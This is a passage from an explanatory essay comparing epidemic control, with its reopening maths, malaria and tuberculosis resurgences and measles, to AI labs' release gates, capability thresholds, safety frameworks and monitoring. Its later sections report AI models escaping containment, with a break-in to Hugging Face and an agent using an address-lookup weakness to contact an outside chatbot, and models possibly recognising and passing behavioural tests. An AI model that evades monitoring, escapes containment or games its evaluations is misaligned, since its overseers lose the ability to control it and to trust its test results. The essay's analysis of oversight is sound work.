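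Attention is also of limited help when people are looking at the wrong thing. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a main valve and a backup valve for relieving excess pressure. An operator sent the command to open the main valve, saw the indicator lights come on and left the backup closed. The lights showed only that the main valve had power. The valve had not opened, and the system exploded. The engineers had not examined the wiring because they trusted the backup to protect against a failure of the main valve.

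## Public health: relaxing control before transmission has fallen

BP's managers had no measure of how close a refinery was to exploding, but officials managing an epidemic can estimate how fast infections will grow if people relax their precautions. They use the *reproduction number*, *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Infections rise when *R* is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

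*R* depends on the disease, on how people behave and on how many of them are immune. The *basic reproduction number*, *R*₀, is its value when nobody is immune and people behave as usual. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, give an *R*₀ of 10 to 20 for measles and 4 to 7 for rubella. Roughly,

*R* = *R*₀ × share of usual contacts that remain × share of people still susceptible

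### What a flat case count means

If daily infections are flat, each infected person is passing the disease on to about one other, so *R* is about 1. If *R*₀ is 3 and hardly anyone is immune, precautions must be preventing about two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise occur. The disease is as infectious as ever, so *R* would rise back towards 3 if everyone stopped taking precautions.

A partial return to normal can be enough to cause trouble. Suppose a city has 1,000 new infections a day at *R* = 1. It reopens offices and restaurants, contacts rise by half, and *R* becomes 1.5. After *n* generations of infection, the daily number is

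1,000 × 1.5ⁿ

If a generation takes five days, the city reaches about 11,400 infections a day after 30 days. The calculation ignores growing immunity, which would slow the spread slightly in a city of several million. The table adds a ten-day delay between infection and report because people take time to fall ill, get tested and receive their results.

| Days after reopening | New infections that day | Cases reported that day |
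|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 3,375 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 5,063 | 2,250 |
| 25 | 7,594 | 3,375 |
| 30 | 11,391 | 5,063 |

Because of the delay, case counts would not yet include the first two generations of infections. On day 10, officials would still see 1,000 cases and might conclude that reopening had done no harm, even though infections had already more than doubled.

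If they bring back every precaution on day 20, once reported cases have more than doubled, *R* returns to 1. But infections stay at about 5,000 a day, and reported cases keep rising for another ten days. To get back to 1,000 infections a day, the city needs stricter precautions than it had at the start. Even if those brought *R* down to 0.8, the return would take about five weeks. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before loosening a precaution than before restoring it.

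In a city with only 10 infections a day, the same reopening would lead to about 114 a day after 30 days and 1,000 a day after about eight weeks. Both cities had a flat count before reopening and depended equally on their precautions, but officials in the second have more time to notice the mistake.

### Plateaus that people create

It may seem a strange coincidence for an epidemic to settle at exactly *R* = 1. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, showed how people's reactions to deaths could bring this about. In a standard epidemic model, an uncontrolled disease rises to a single peak and declines once enough people are immune. Weitz and colleagues added people who reduce their contacts when deaths rise and resume them when deaths fall. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, their model gives

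*R* = *R*₀ / (1 + (*δ*/*δ*c)ᵏ)

Here *δ* is the number of deaths per day, *δ*c is the number at which people's caution halves transmission, and *k* is how sharply they react. When deaths are high, *R* falls below 1 and the epidemic shrinks. People then relax, *R* rises above 1, and deaths increase again. The two tendencies balance at *R* = 1, where

*δ* = *δ*c × (*R*₀ − 1)^(1/*k*)

In one of the simulations, 10 million people face a disease with an *R*₀ of 3 that kills 1% of those infected, and transmission halves at 50 deaths a day. With *k* = 1, deaths level off at about 100 a day, which implies about 10,000 infections a day. The epidemic would start to decline by itself only after about two-thirds of the population had caught the disease, which would take about 22 months at that rate.

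The height of the plateau depends on *δ*c, which reflects how many deaths people will tolerate. If *δ*c doubled, deaths would level off at twice the number. A stable death count may therefore reflect public tolerance as much as any property of the disease.

Delays make the balance less steady. When Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before each death to their model, deaths rose and fell in waves, and longer stays produced larger waves. When people responded to the total number of deaths so far, which never falls, they stayed cautious and deaths dropped quickly after the peak. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* also argues that people's own caution can hold an epidemic near *R* = 1. It cites the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where far fewer people fell ill than predicted by models that included official containment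 measures but not the public's own changes in behaviour.

Weitz and colleagues compared their model with daily deaths up to June 7, 2020 in 17 American states, and with Google data on people's movement. As the model predicted, deaths tended to fall much more slowly than they had risen. The model also predicted that people would keep reducing their movement until deaths peaked, but in every state except New York and Washington, movement started to increase before then.

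The researchers could reproduce this pattern by adding fatigue, so that people went out more even as deaths rose, and lasting habits, such as wearing masks, that made each contact less risky. They present this as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the effects of behaviour are hard to separate from other influences. If they are right about fatigue, many people relaxed because they were tired of precautions, which is different from complacency. Telling them the danger had not passed might have made little difference.

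### Reopening in 2020

In April 2020 the White House published "gating criteria" for American states that wanted to reopen. Before each phase, a state was supposed to have seen 14 days of decline in the number of people with COVID-like symptoms, and in either cases or the share of tests that were positive. Its hospitals were also supposed to be able to treat every patient without emergency measures.

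A falling case count is better evidence than a flat one, but it only shows that *R* is below 1 while the precautions are in place. Suppose a state has an *R* of 0.9. Its daily infections fall by about a quarter over two weeks, so it meets the criterion on cases. If reopening then increases contacts by half, *R* rises to 1.35 and infections double in about 12 days. Two weeks between phases would also leave little time to notice the change. With a ten-day reporting delay, the cases reported on day 14 come from infections on day 4, before a full generation of transmission has passed since reopening.

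Many US states began to relax their restrictions in mid-May 2020. *State-level needs for social distancing and contact tracing to contain COVID-19* (Chiu, Fischer and Ndeffo-Mbah, 2020) fitted a model of transmission to each state's cases and deaths. It found that by July 22 only three states were on track to curb their epidemics. Another 39, along with the District of Columbia, might have had to double their testing or contact tracing, reverse a quarter of their reopening, or both. The remaining eight needed to do even more.

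These results suggest that most states relaxed restrictions before they had enough testing and tracing to replace them. The results do not show why. A governor may have misread a falling case count, or may have understood the risk and decided that businesses could not stay closed any longer.

Relaxing the rules did not always return transmission to its original level. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* examined 52 countries and found that the link between movement and transmission changed in 80% of them after governments relaxed strict measures. Where it changed, movement typically explained 74% of the variation in transmission before the relaxation and only 30% afterwards. Where a clear link remained, the same amount of movement went with less transmission than before, probably because people continued to keep their distance. The effect of lifting a rule therefore also depends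 on how cautious people choose to remain, and for how long.

### Malaria after successful control

COVID-19 restrictions lasted months, but malaria programmes have often had to continue for decades. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) lists 75 cases from the literature, in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, in which malaria increased again after control measures had reduced it. The reports reviewed attributed 68 of these resurgences at least partly to a weakened control programme, while only 24 involved resistance to drugs or insecticides.

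| Place | Under control | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 17 cases in 1963, down from 2.8 million in 1946 | Authorities stopped spraying homes with insecticide | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
| Zanzibar | Under 5% of people infected in 1967, down from 76% in 1957 | The president suspended spraying because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof" | 54% infected on the island of Unguja by 1973 |
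| Thailand | 1.7% of blood samples positive in 1969 | Foreign donors phased out their support | 8% positive within six years |
| India | About 100,000 cases in 1965 | The United States stopped supplying insecticide and India could not replace it all | 6 million cases in 1976 |
| Garki, Nigeria | Under 5% of people infected | A pilot project ended | About 50% infected |

The 17 cases in Sri Lanka were probably a fair measure of how little malaria remained, and 11 of the patients had caught it abroad. The authorities were also following the World Health Organization's eradication guidance, which called for an end to spraying where transmission seemed to have stopped. But the mosquitoes remained and the climate still suited malaria, so it could spread again once spraying ended. Weak surveillance and the movement of people for mining and farming made the resurgence worse.

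Cohen and colleagues call the underlying problem an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. As a programme succeeds, fewer people see the disease, and donors and managers lose interest in preventing it. In Swaziland, people stopped regarding malaria as a public health problem in the 1950s. By the end of the 1960s, the control programme had shrunk from 36 staff to seven, and epidemics of thousands of cases followed. In Mauritius, officials ended regular testing and cut back mosquito control after the country was certified malaria-free. A natural disaster then allowed malaria to return.

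Complacency explains only some of the 68 weakened programmes. Shortage of money was the most common explanation and contributed to more than half. Complacency or other poor management was reported as a cause in 32, and some programmes had more than one problem. India's programme seems to have weakened because it lacked insecticide, not because of complacency, and the project in Garki was always meant to be temporary. Funding also fell short for different reasons. In Thailand, donors appear to have moved their money elsewhere because malaria had declined, whereas in the highlands of western Kenya the local government inherited a spraying programme that would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget.

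The evidence for these explanations is also fairly thin. Cohen and colleagues counted 273 suggested causes and found in-depth analysis to support only 45, though 27 of those concerned weakened programmes. Like studies of disasters, the review also selected its cases by outcome, since it started from places where malaria had come back. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues cite a list of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, and their search found later resurgences in only four. Taiwan, where malaria could once spread easily, was among those that avoided a resurgence.

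*Resurgent and delayed malaria* gives better evidence that withdrawing control can cause a resurgence. In Uganda, malaria returned quickly after a successful programme of spraying and bed nets ended, and came back under control when spraying resumed. An unrelated change, such as a wet year, could explain this pattern only if it coincided with both decisions.

The paper also explains that resurgence is not inevitable if countries have greatly reduced the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or improved diagnosis and treatment, and sustain those improvements. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that economic development can slowly lower the intrinsic potential for transmission until active control is no longer necessary. A health ministry would therefore need to know whether *R*₀ itself had fallen, and it cannot tell that from a low case count.

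Malaria declined substantially in Ethiopia's Amhara region between 2004 and 2018, and the government began an elimination programme there in 2017. Malaria has since increased markedly. *Resurgence of malaria in the Amhara Region, Ethiopia (2014–2024)* suggests that earlier success may have reduced vigilance and made weaknesses in the health system harder to see.

### Tuberculosis in New York and Baltimore

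In *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (1991), the physician Lee Reichman describes a similar pattern in which a programme's indicators improve, people see less need for it, its funding disappears, and the disease returns.

New York City spent about $40 million a year on tuberculosis between 1968 and 1973. By 1978 spending had fallen to between $23 million and $25 million, and inflation had reduced its value further. Yet *TB Notes* (2000), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that the city had fewer reported cases in 1978 than in any previous year. Anyone comparing spending with cases could have concluded that the city had been overspending. New York State then ended a contract that had paid for half the programme, and direct federal support fell from $1.4 million in 1979 to $283,000 in 1980.

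*Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden et al., 1995) reports that over the next 14 years the number of patients nearly tripled and the share with drug-resistant infections more than doubled. Tuberculosis patients must take medicine for months, and those who stop early can remain infectious and develop resistant strains. Reichman cites a study of one large hospital that lost track of 159 of the 178 patients it discharged on treatment. Staff in the city's programme had grown used to the yearly increases. When asked about them, one long-serving employee said, "We thought that's just the way it was."

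Budget cuts were only one cause. The CDC history also lists HIV, poverty, homelessness, imprisonment and immigration from countries with more tuberculosis. A fiscal crisis in the city led to many of the cuts, so officials may have known the danger and felt they had no choice.

Baltimore also had an HIV epidemic, but its tuberculosis rate fell by 81% between 1978 and 1992. In 1978 the city began *directly observed therapy*, in which health workers watch patients take their medicine, for high-risk patients at its clinics, and in 1981 it extended the programme across the city. The two cities differed in other ways, and the account of Baltimore's success comes partly from its own clinic staff, but HIV alone did not make a resurgence inevitable.

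New York's recovery supports the same conclusion. Between 1992 and 1994 the city expanded directly observed therapy from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300, and reported cases fell by 21%. Frieden, who ran the programme during those years, had an interest in crediting it with the decline, but the pattern of cases supports that claim. Cases fell in groups whose infections were likely to be recent, and rose among elderly and foreign-born people, who were more likely to have caught tuberculosis many years earlier. This is what one would expect if better treatment had interrupted transmission.

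### Measles after elimination

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread there continuously. *Measles Update* reports only 4,056 cases and three deaths from 2001 to 2022, in a country of some 300 million people.

On November 17, 2026, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that in each country the same strain had circulated without interruption for at least 12 months. The United States had confirmed more than 5,400 cases in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026).

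Measles vaccination among American kindergarten children had been falling for several years, from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. The recommended level for keeping measles out is 95%, and KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) found that more than three-quarters of states were below that level.

Two doses give about 97% protection, so a fall of 2.8 percentage points in vaccination coverage raised the share of these children who were still susceptible from about 7.7% to 10.4%, an increase of roughly a third. With an *R*₀ of 12 and no other precautions, that would raise *R* from about 0.9 to about 1.2. This is only an illustration, because it applies the kindergarten figures to everyone and assumes people mix evenly, but it shows how a modest decline in protection could end a long quiet period.

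Unvaccinated people often live near one another. Kumar and Lo point out that in 2025, when the United States had its highest measles count since elimination, fewer than 1% of counties had 20 or more cases. They warn that national and even state averages can hide clusters large enough to sustain an outbreak. An official watching only the national vaccination rate in 2019–20 would have seen it above the target.

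It is harder to say how much complacency contributed. Kumar and Lo attribute the decline in vaccination, in the United States and elsewhere, to misinformation, political argument, poor access to vaccines and disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cohen and colleagues wrote more generally in 2012 that parents who no longer see a disease as a threat may decide against vaccination. Both explanations may be true, since a rumour about a vaccine is probably more persuasive to parents who have never seen a child with measles.

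The decline can also be reversed, and it does not happen everywhere. 7News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) quotes PAHO's director as saying that Canada, which lost its status in 2025, has since stopped the outbreak that caused the loss. Cohen and colleagues noted that many countries had kept vaccination rates high long after people had stopped seeing the diseases. They recommended making malaria control routine work too, with a long-term budget that does not depend on how many people are currently ill.

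### The cost of keeping controls too long

Precautions can also do harm, so these cases don't imply that officials should never relax them. COVID-19 closures cost people schooling, income and time with their families. They also weakened protection against other diseases and may have helped measles to return. *A health and economic evaluation of the spatial spillover effect* reports that the pandemic and its lockdowns disrupted childhood vaccination. The share of the world's children who received a first dose of measles vaccine fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, and had recovered only to 83% by 2022.

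Money spent on one disease also cannot be spent on others. In western Kenya, continuing to spray would have left the district nothing for the rest of its health care. Stopping may be reasonable for a government in that position, even if it knows malaria will increase.

People may also stop cooperating with a precaution that lasts too long or seems not to work. Cohen and colleagues found seven resurgences that reports linked partly to a loss of public cooperation. In French Guiana, cockroaches and other household pests became resistant to the insecticide, and residents seem to have concluded that spraying was useless.

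Some controls also restrict people's freedom. New York's tuberculosis programme could use increasingly restrictive measures, including detention, against patients with active disease. The city's health code does not allow the same measures against people who refuse treatment for latent infection, which is not contagious but may become active later. In their history of the programme, two directors agreed with that limit, although it made prevention harder.

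### Where the comparison with AI fails

A flat count of AI incidents, like a flat count of infections, reflects both a hazard and the precautions against it. But AI risk has no equivalent of *R*. Epidemiologists can use today's infections to predict next week's because infections cause further infections, whereas a wrong answer from the retailer's agent does not normally cause more wrong answers. If the retailer halved its checks on the agent's replies, harm might rise by a tenth or by a factor of ten, and no general formula would predict the increase.

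Some AI failures do spread, as when thieves share a trick for getting refunds from a retailer's AI system. The retailer could measure how quickly attempts were increasing, but that rate would apply only to that trick and would be useless once the retailer had fixed the flaw.

Epidemiologists can also learn from earlier outbreaks, because measles behaves much the same from one year to the next. An AI company may replace its model with one that has new abilities, and earlier incident counts then don't show what would happen without safeguards. In malaria control, *R*₀ is at least an established, rough measure of the danger that remains when nobody is ill. An AI company without such a measure has to argue case by case that a danger remains and how large it is.

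An epidemic usually gives some warning too. Reported cases in the reopened city began to rise after about two weeks, and officials still had time to act, although controlling the outbreak had become harder. An AI company that loosens a safeguard against a rare but catastrophic failure might see no smaller failures first. Relaxing slightly, watching the numbers and reversing if necessary therefore works much better for frequent, minor errors than for rare, catastrophic ones.

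The comparison can also make relaxation look more dangerous than it is. In the city, a 50% increase in contacts led to 11 times as many infections within a month. If the retailer's agent handled 50% more conversations of the same kind, it would probably give only about 50% more wrong answers.

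## How release gates in AI labs work

AI companies base their release gates on estimates of how much harm a model could do without safeguards, though they have no equivalent of *R*₀. A company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model may have crossed that threshold, even if no one has been harmed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, compares company frameworks and lists conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests among their shared features.

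### One model at the gate

Suppose a company has trained a new model for its chatbot. Its staff begin with a *threat model*, a specific account of how the model could contribute to a disaster. In this one, a person with a biology degree uses the chatbot to produce and release a known pathogen.

The company then sets a threshold for how much help would be too much. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

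Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes to estimate how much a model would help. They may ask the model difficult questions about laboratory methods, or have novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without its help. They may also test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

Somebody must then compare the results with the threshold. Suppose the company's biologists think that a score of 80% on the laboratory questions would mean real help for a novice. The company shouldn't wait for a score of 80%, because a model can improve between tests as users find better prompts and developers add tools or further training. It needs a safety margin:

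alert score = danger score − (monthly gain × months until the next test) − measurement error

If the danger score is 80%, scores have been rising by three points a month, the next test is six months away, and the measurement could be off by five points, the alert score is 80 − 18 − 5, or 57%. The company then treats a model that scores 61% as if it had crossed the threshold, even though it is below the danger score. Anthropic's first policy included a fixed sixfold buffer between tests and thresholds. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support an exact figure.

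Once the score passes the alert level, the company has to show that its safeguards would stop the person with the biology degree. Anthropic uses access controls, security measures against theft of the model, and filters that screen conversations. It tests the filters by attacking them, and pays outsiders through a bug bounty programme to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company set a goal of finding weaknesses at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. It built an automated attack system, compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic assessed its own work, but a deliberate attack is still much better evidence that safeguards work than a year without incidents.

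The evidence then goes to people who can block the release. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If leadership approves the release, the company usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and test results. Staff then monitor how people use the model and test it again when its abilities change or the next assessment is due.

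### Why a clean record does not open the gate

A company that relied on incident counts could easily reach the wrong decision about this chatbot. The yearly number of successful attacks is roughly

serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the model makes an attempt succeed

Suppose two people a year make a serious attempt, the safeguards miss one attempt in 20, and the model gives those who get through a 50% chance of success. The company should expect 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. It has about a 61% chance of seeing none in a decade. If it removed the safeguards after ten years without a successful attack, it should expect an average of one a year.

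A capability threshold protects against this mistake because it depends only on the last factor, which testers can study before anyone attempts an attack. Ten years without an attack would not lower the model's score on the laboratory questions, so the company would still need its safeguards. The threshold also guards against complacently keeping the same safeguards as models improve. If a new model scores higher than the last one, the company has to act even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody has proposed loosening anything.

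The protection fails if the company misjudges what the model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Capability thresholds also work better for misuse than for *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A company can assume that some users are malicious and ask only what the model could do for them. It can make the same assumption about the model while the model is too weak to do serious damage. Once the model is strong enough, the company has to consider how likely it is to misbehave, and much of that evidence comes from behavioural tests. A model that recognises those tests can pass them, as some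 of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may have done. The gate then relies on the kind of stable, reassuring result it was meant to replace.

### The rules at three companies

Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, and still lists version 3.4, in force since July, as current. OpenAI sets out its basic rules in its Preparedness Framework, which it is rewriting, and describes newer controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The column for Google DeepMind describes the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

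| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
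| What stops | Development and deployment, in two defined competitive situations | Release at High, and also development at Critical, until safeguards are sufficient | General release, until the governance body accepts the safety case |
| Reassessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | A safety review before each new stage of use | Repeated tests, with alerts meant to give warning before a model reaches a level |

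Anthropic's rules concentrate on analysis. Its Risk Reports must describe each threat, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Not every release comes with a report, but the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Because the comparison is with models already analysed, several small improvements released without an analysis can add up to a difference that requires one.

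Anthropic also commits to either keeping the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or reporting noteworthy changes to them, usually in the next Risk Report. For the threshold on known weapons, it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its current ones.

Anthropic's promises to stop cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

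These conditions explicitly address competitive pressure. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. It may therefore justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report, and the company must describe what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards. Outsiders could then at least see that the company went ahead because of competition and not because it believed the model was safe.

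In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety framework, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

OpenAI's main rules depend on two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It must reduce the risk of a Critical model to the same standard during development, even if it plans no release, because a model can do harm inside the company long before it reaches a customer.

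OpenAI's newer controls divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model in internal deployment can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and first tests how well the model is aligned and how easily staff can monitor it. External deployment adds users who may want to cause harm, so OpenAI runs more tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

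This order also lets one stage inform the next. Before an external release, staff review the alerts the model set off while employees used it. Hsu and Arnesen found that models can behave considerably differently in real work than in tests, so these alerts may reveal problems the tests missed.

Google DeepMind's early-warning tests work much like the margin in the chatbot example. When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, staff must write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The company makes the model generally available only after the governance body finds the safety case adequate. In the 2025 version, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities.

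### The gate in use at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most advanced models several times in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

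OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and because of preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. Safety rules have usually tightened after incidents, and the first reason fits that pattern. The second is an example of the gate working as intended, since OpenAI acted on what Astra might be able to do. It is hard to know whether the capability evidence would have been enough without the break-in, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to the escape of an unreleased model.

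Some of the new controls depended on a model's capability. OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol. On August 7, when it determined that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If a violation of a critical security boundary is likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

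OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. After a year without a serious alert, managers might well see that as an expense to cut.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise used a weakness in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞. The monitoring worked much as planned, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

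OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers to internet access. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that the improvements made after the Hugging Face break-in were insufficient. The August pause had therefore ended before the containment was good enough, though OpenAI had described some of that work as unfinished.

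A different gate applied on September 28, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful to show, so it is good evidence that the gate can stop a commercially valuable release. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, and two escapes had occurred in the preceding weeks. The same gate might not stop a release after two years without incidents.

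By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all research work that runs a model and halts its output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. In a case like September's, the system would shorten only the delay after someone decides to intervene.

OpenAI also wants a gate on training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the same day as the GPT-6.1 delay, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. This would shift the burden of proof from those who want to stop a run to those who want to continue it. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft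 or a nuclear plant.

### What the law makes binding

Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change. They must also publish a report when they release a new advanced model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company has to stop. It mostly requires companies to keep their own promises, which may be weak.

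The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories agree to define acceptable levels of risk in advance and to give regulators a report on each model before putting it on the market. Under these rules, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if further training or a new integration increases the risk, even if, as is common, the company has only given an existing model new tools and doesn't call it a new model.

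The legal duties do not necessarily cover the promises that attract the most attention. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both laws. That document is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements, such as SB 53's, in separate documents. A company that loosened a threshold in its better-known policy might therefore still be found to have followed its legal framework.

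### Thresholds that are hard to apply

A threshold can only trigger action if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's attempt to define a precise threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult this is. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress became twice as fast and automated research was a plausible reason.

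Anthropic explains the second condition with an example. If companies in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. Progress at double speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Suppose human researchers start to run out of ideas, and without AI the yearly improvement would fall from ninefold to threefold. AI researchers contribute another factor of three, so the total stays at nine. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because a threefold improvement takes half a year instead of a full one. Yet in version 3.4 Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold, because the overall pace has not increased. It reasoned that if the two effects keep cancelling each other, progress should continue steadily and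 not run out of control.

This choice is defensible because Anthropic intended the threshold to detect runaway progress. But the total is steady only because two opposite trends offset each other. If human progress recovered, the yearly improvement would rise to 27-fold, and by then the company would depend on AI for much of its research. The first condition might detect this, but only once the models could replace the entire research staff. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

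The other thresholds also contain many vague words. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the model had helped "significantly" in the same novice trial, and a company under pressure to release would tend to prefer the expert who said it had not.

### Rule-outs that rest on judgement

Companies often pass a gate by making a *rule-out*, a conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold or does not pose a particular danger. The easiest rule-outs rely on showing that the model is unable to cause the harm. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, giving models five tests of their ability to avoid oversight and 11 of their ability to reason about their own situation. They argued that a model which fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly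 working against its developers. None of the models performed at a worrying level.

An argument from inability, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, has the advantage that it clearly stops applying when a later model starts passing the capability tests. The company then has to find another argument. The weakness is that a capable model can look incapable if testers fail to draw out its full abilities.

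For more capable models, companies rely on arguments with many parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It cites experience with the company's earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that each line of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

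The value of combining the four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an observer begins with even odds that a model is dangerous, and each line is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is safe. Four independent lines would reduce the chance of danger to 1 in 257, or about 0.4%. If a single flaw could make all four look reassuring, they would count as one line, and the chance would be 1 in 5.

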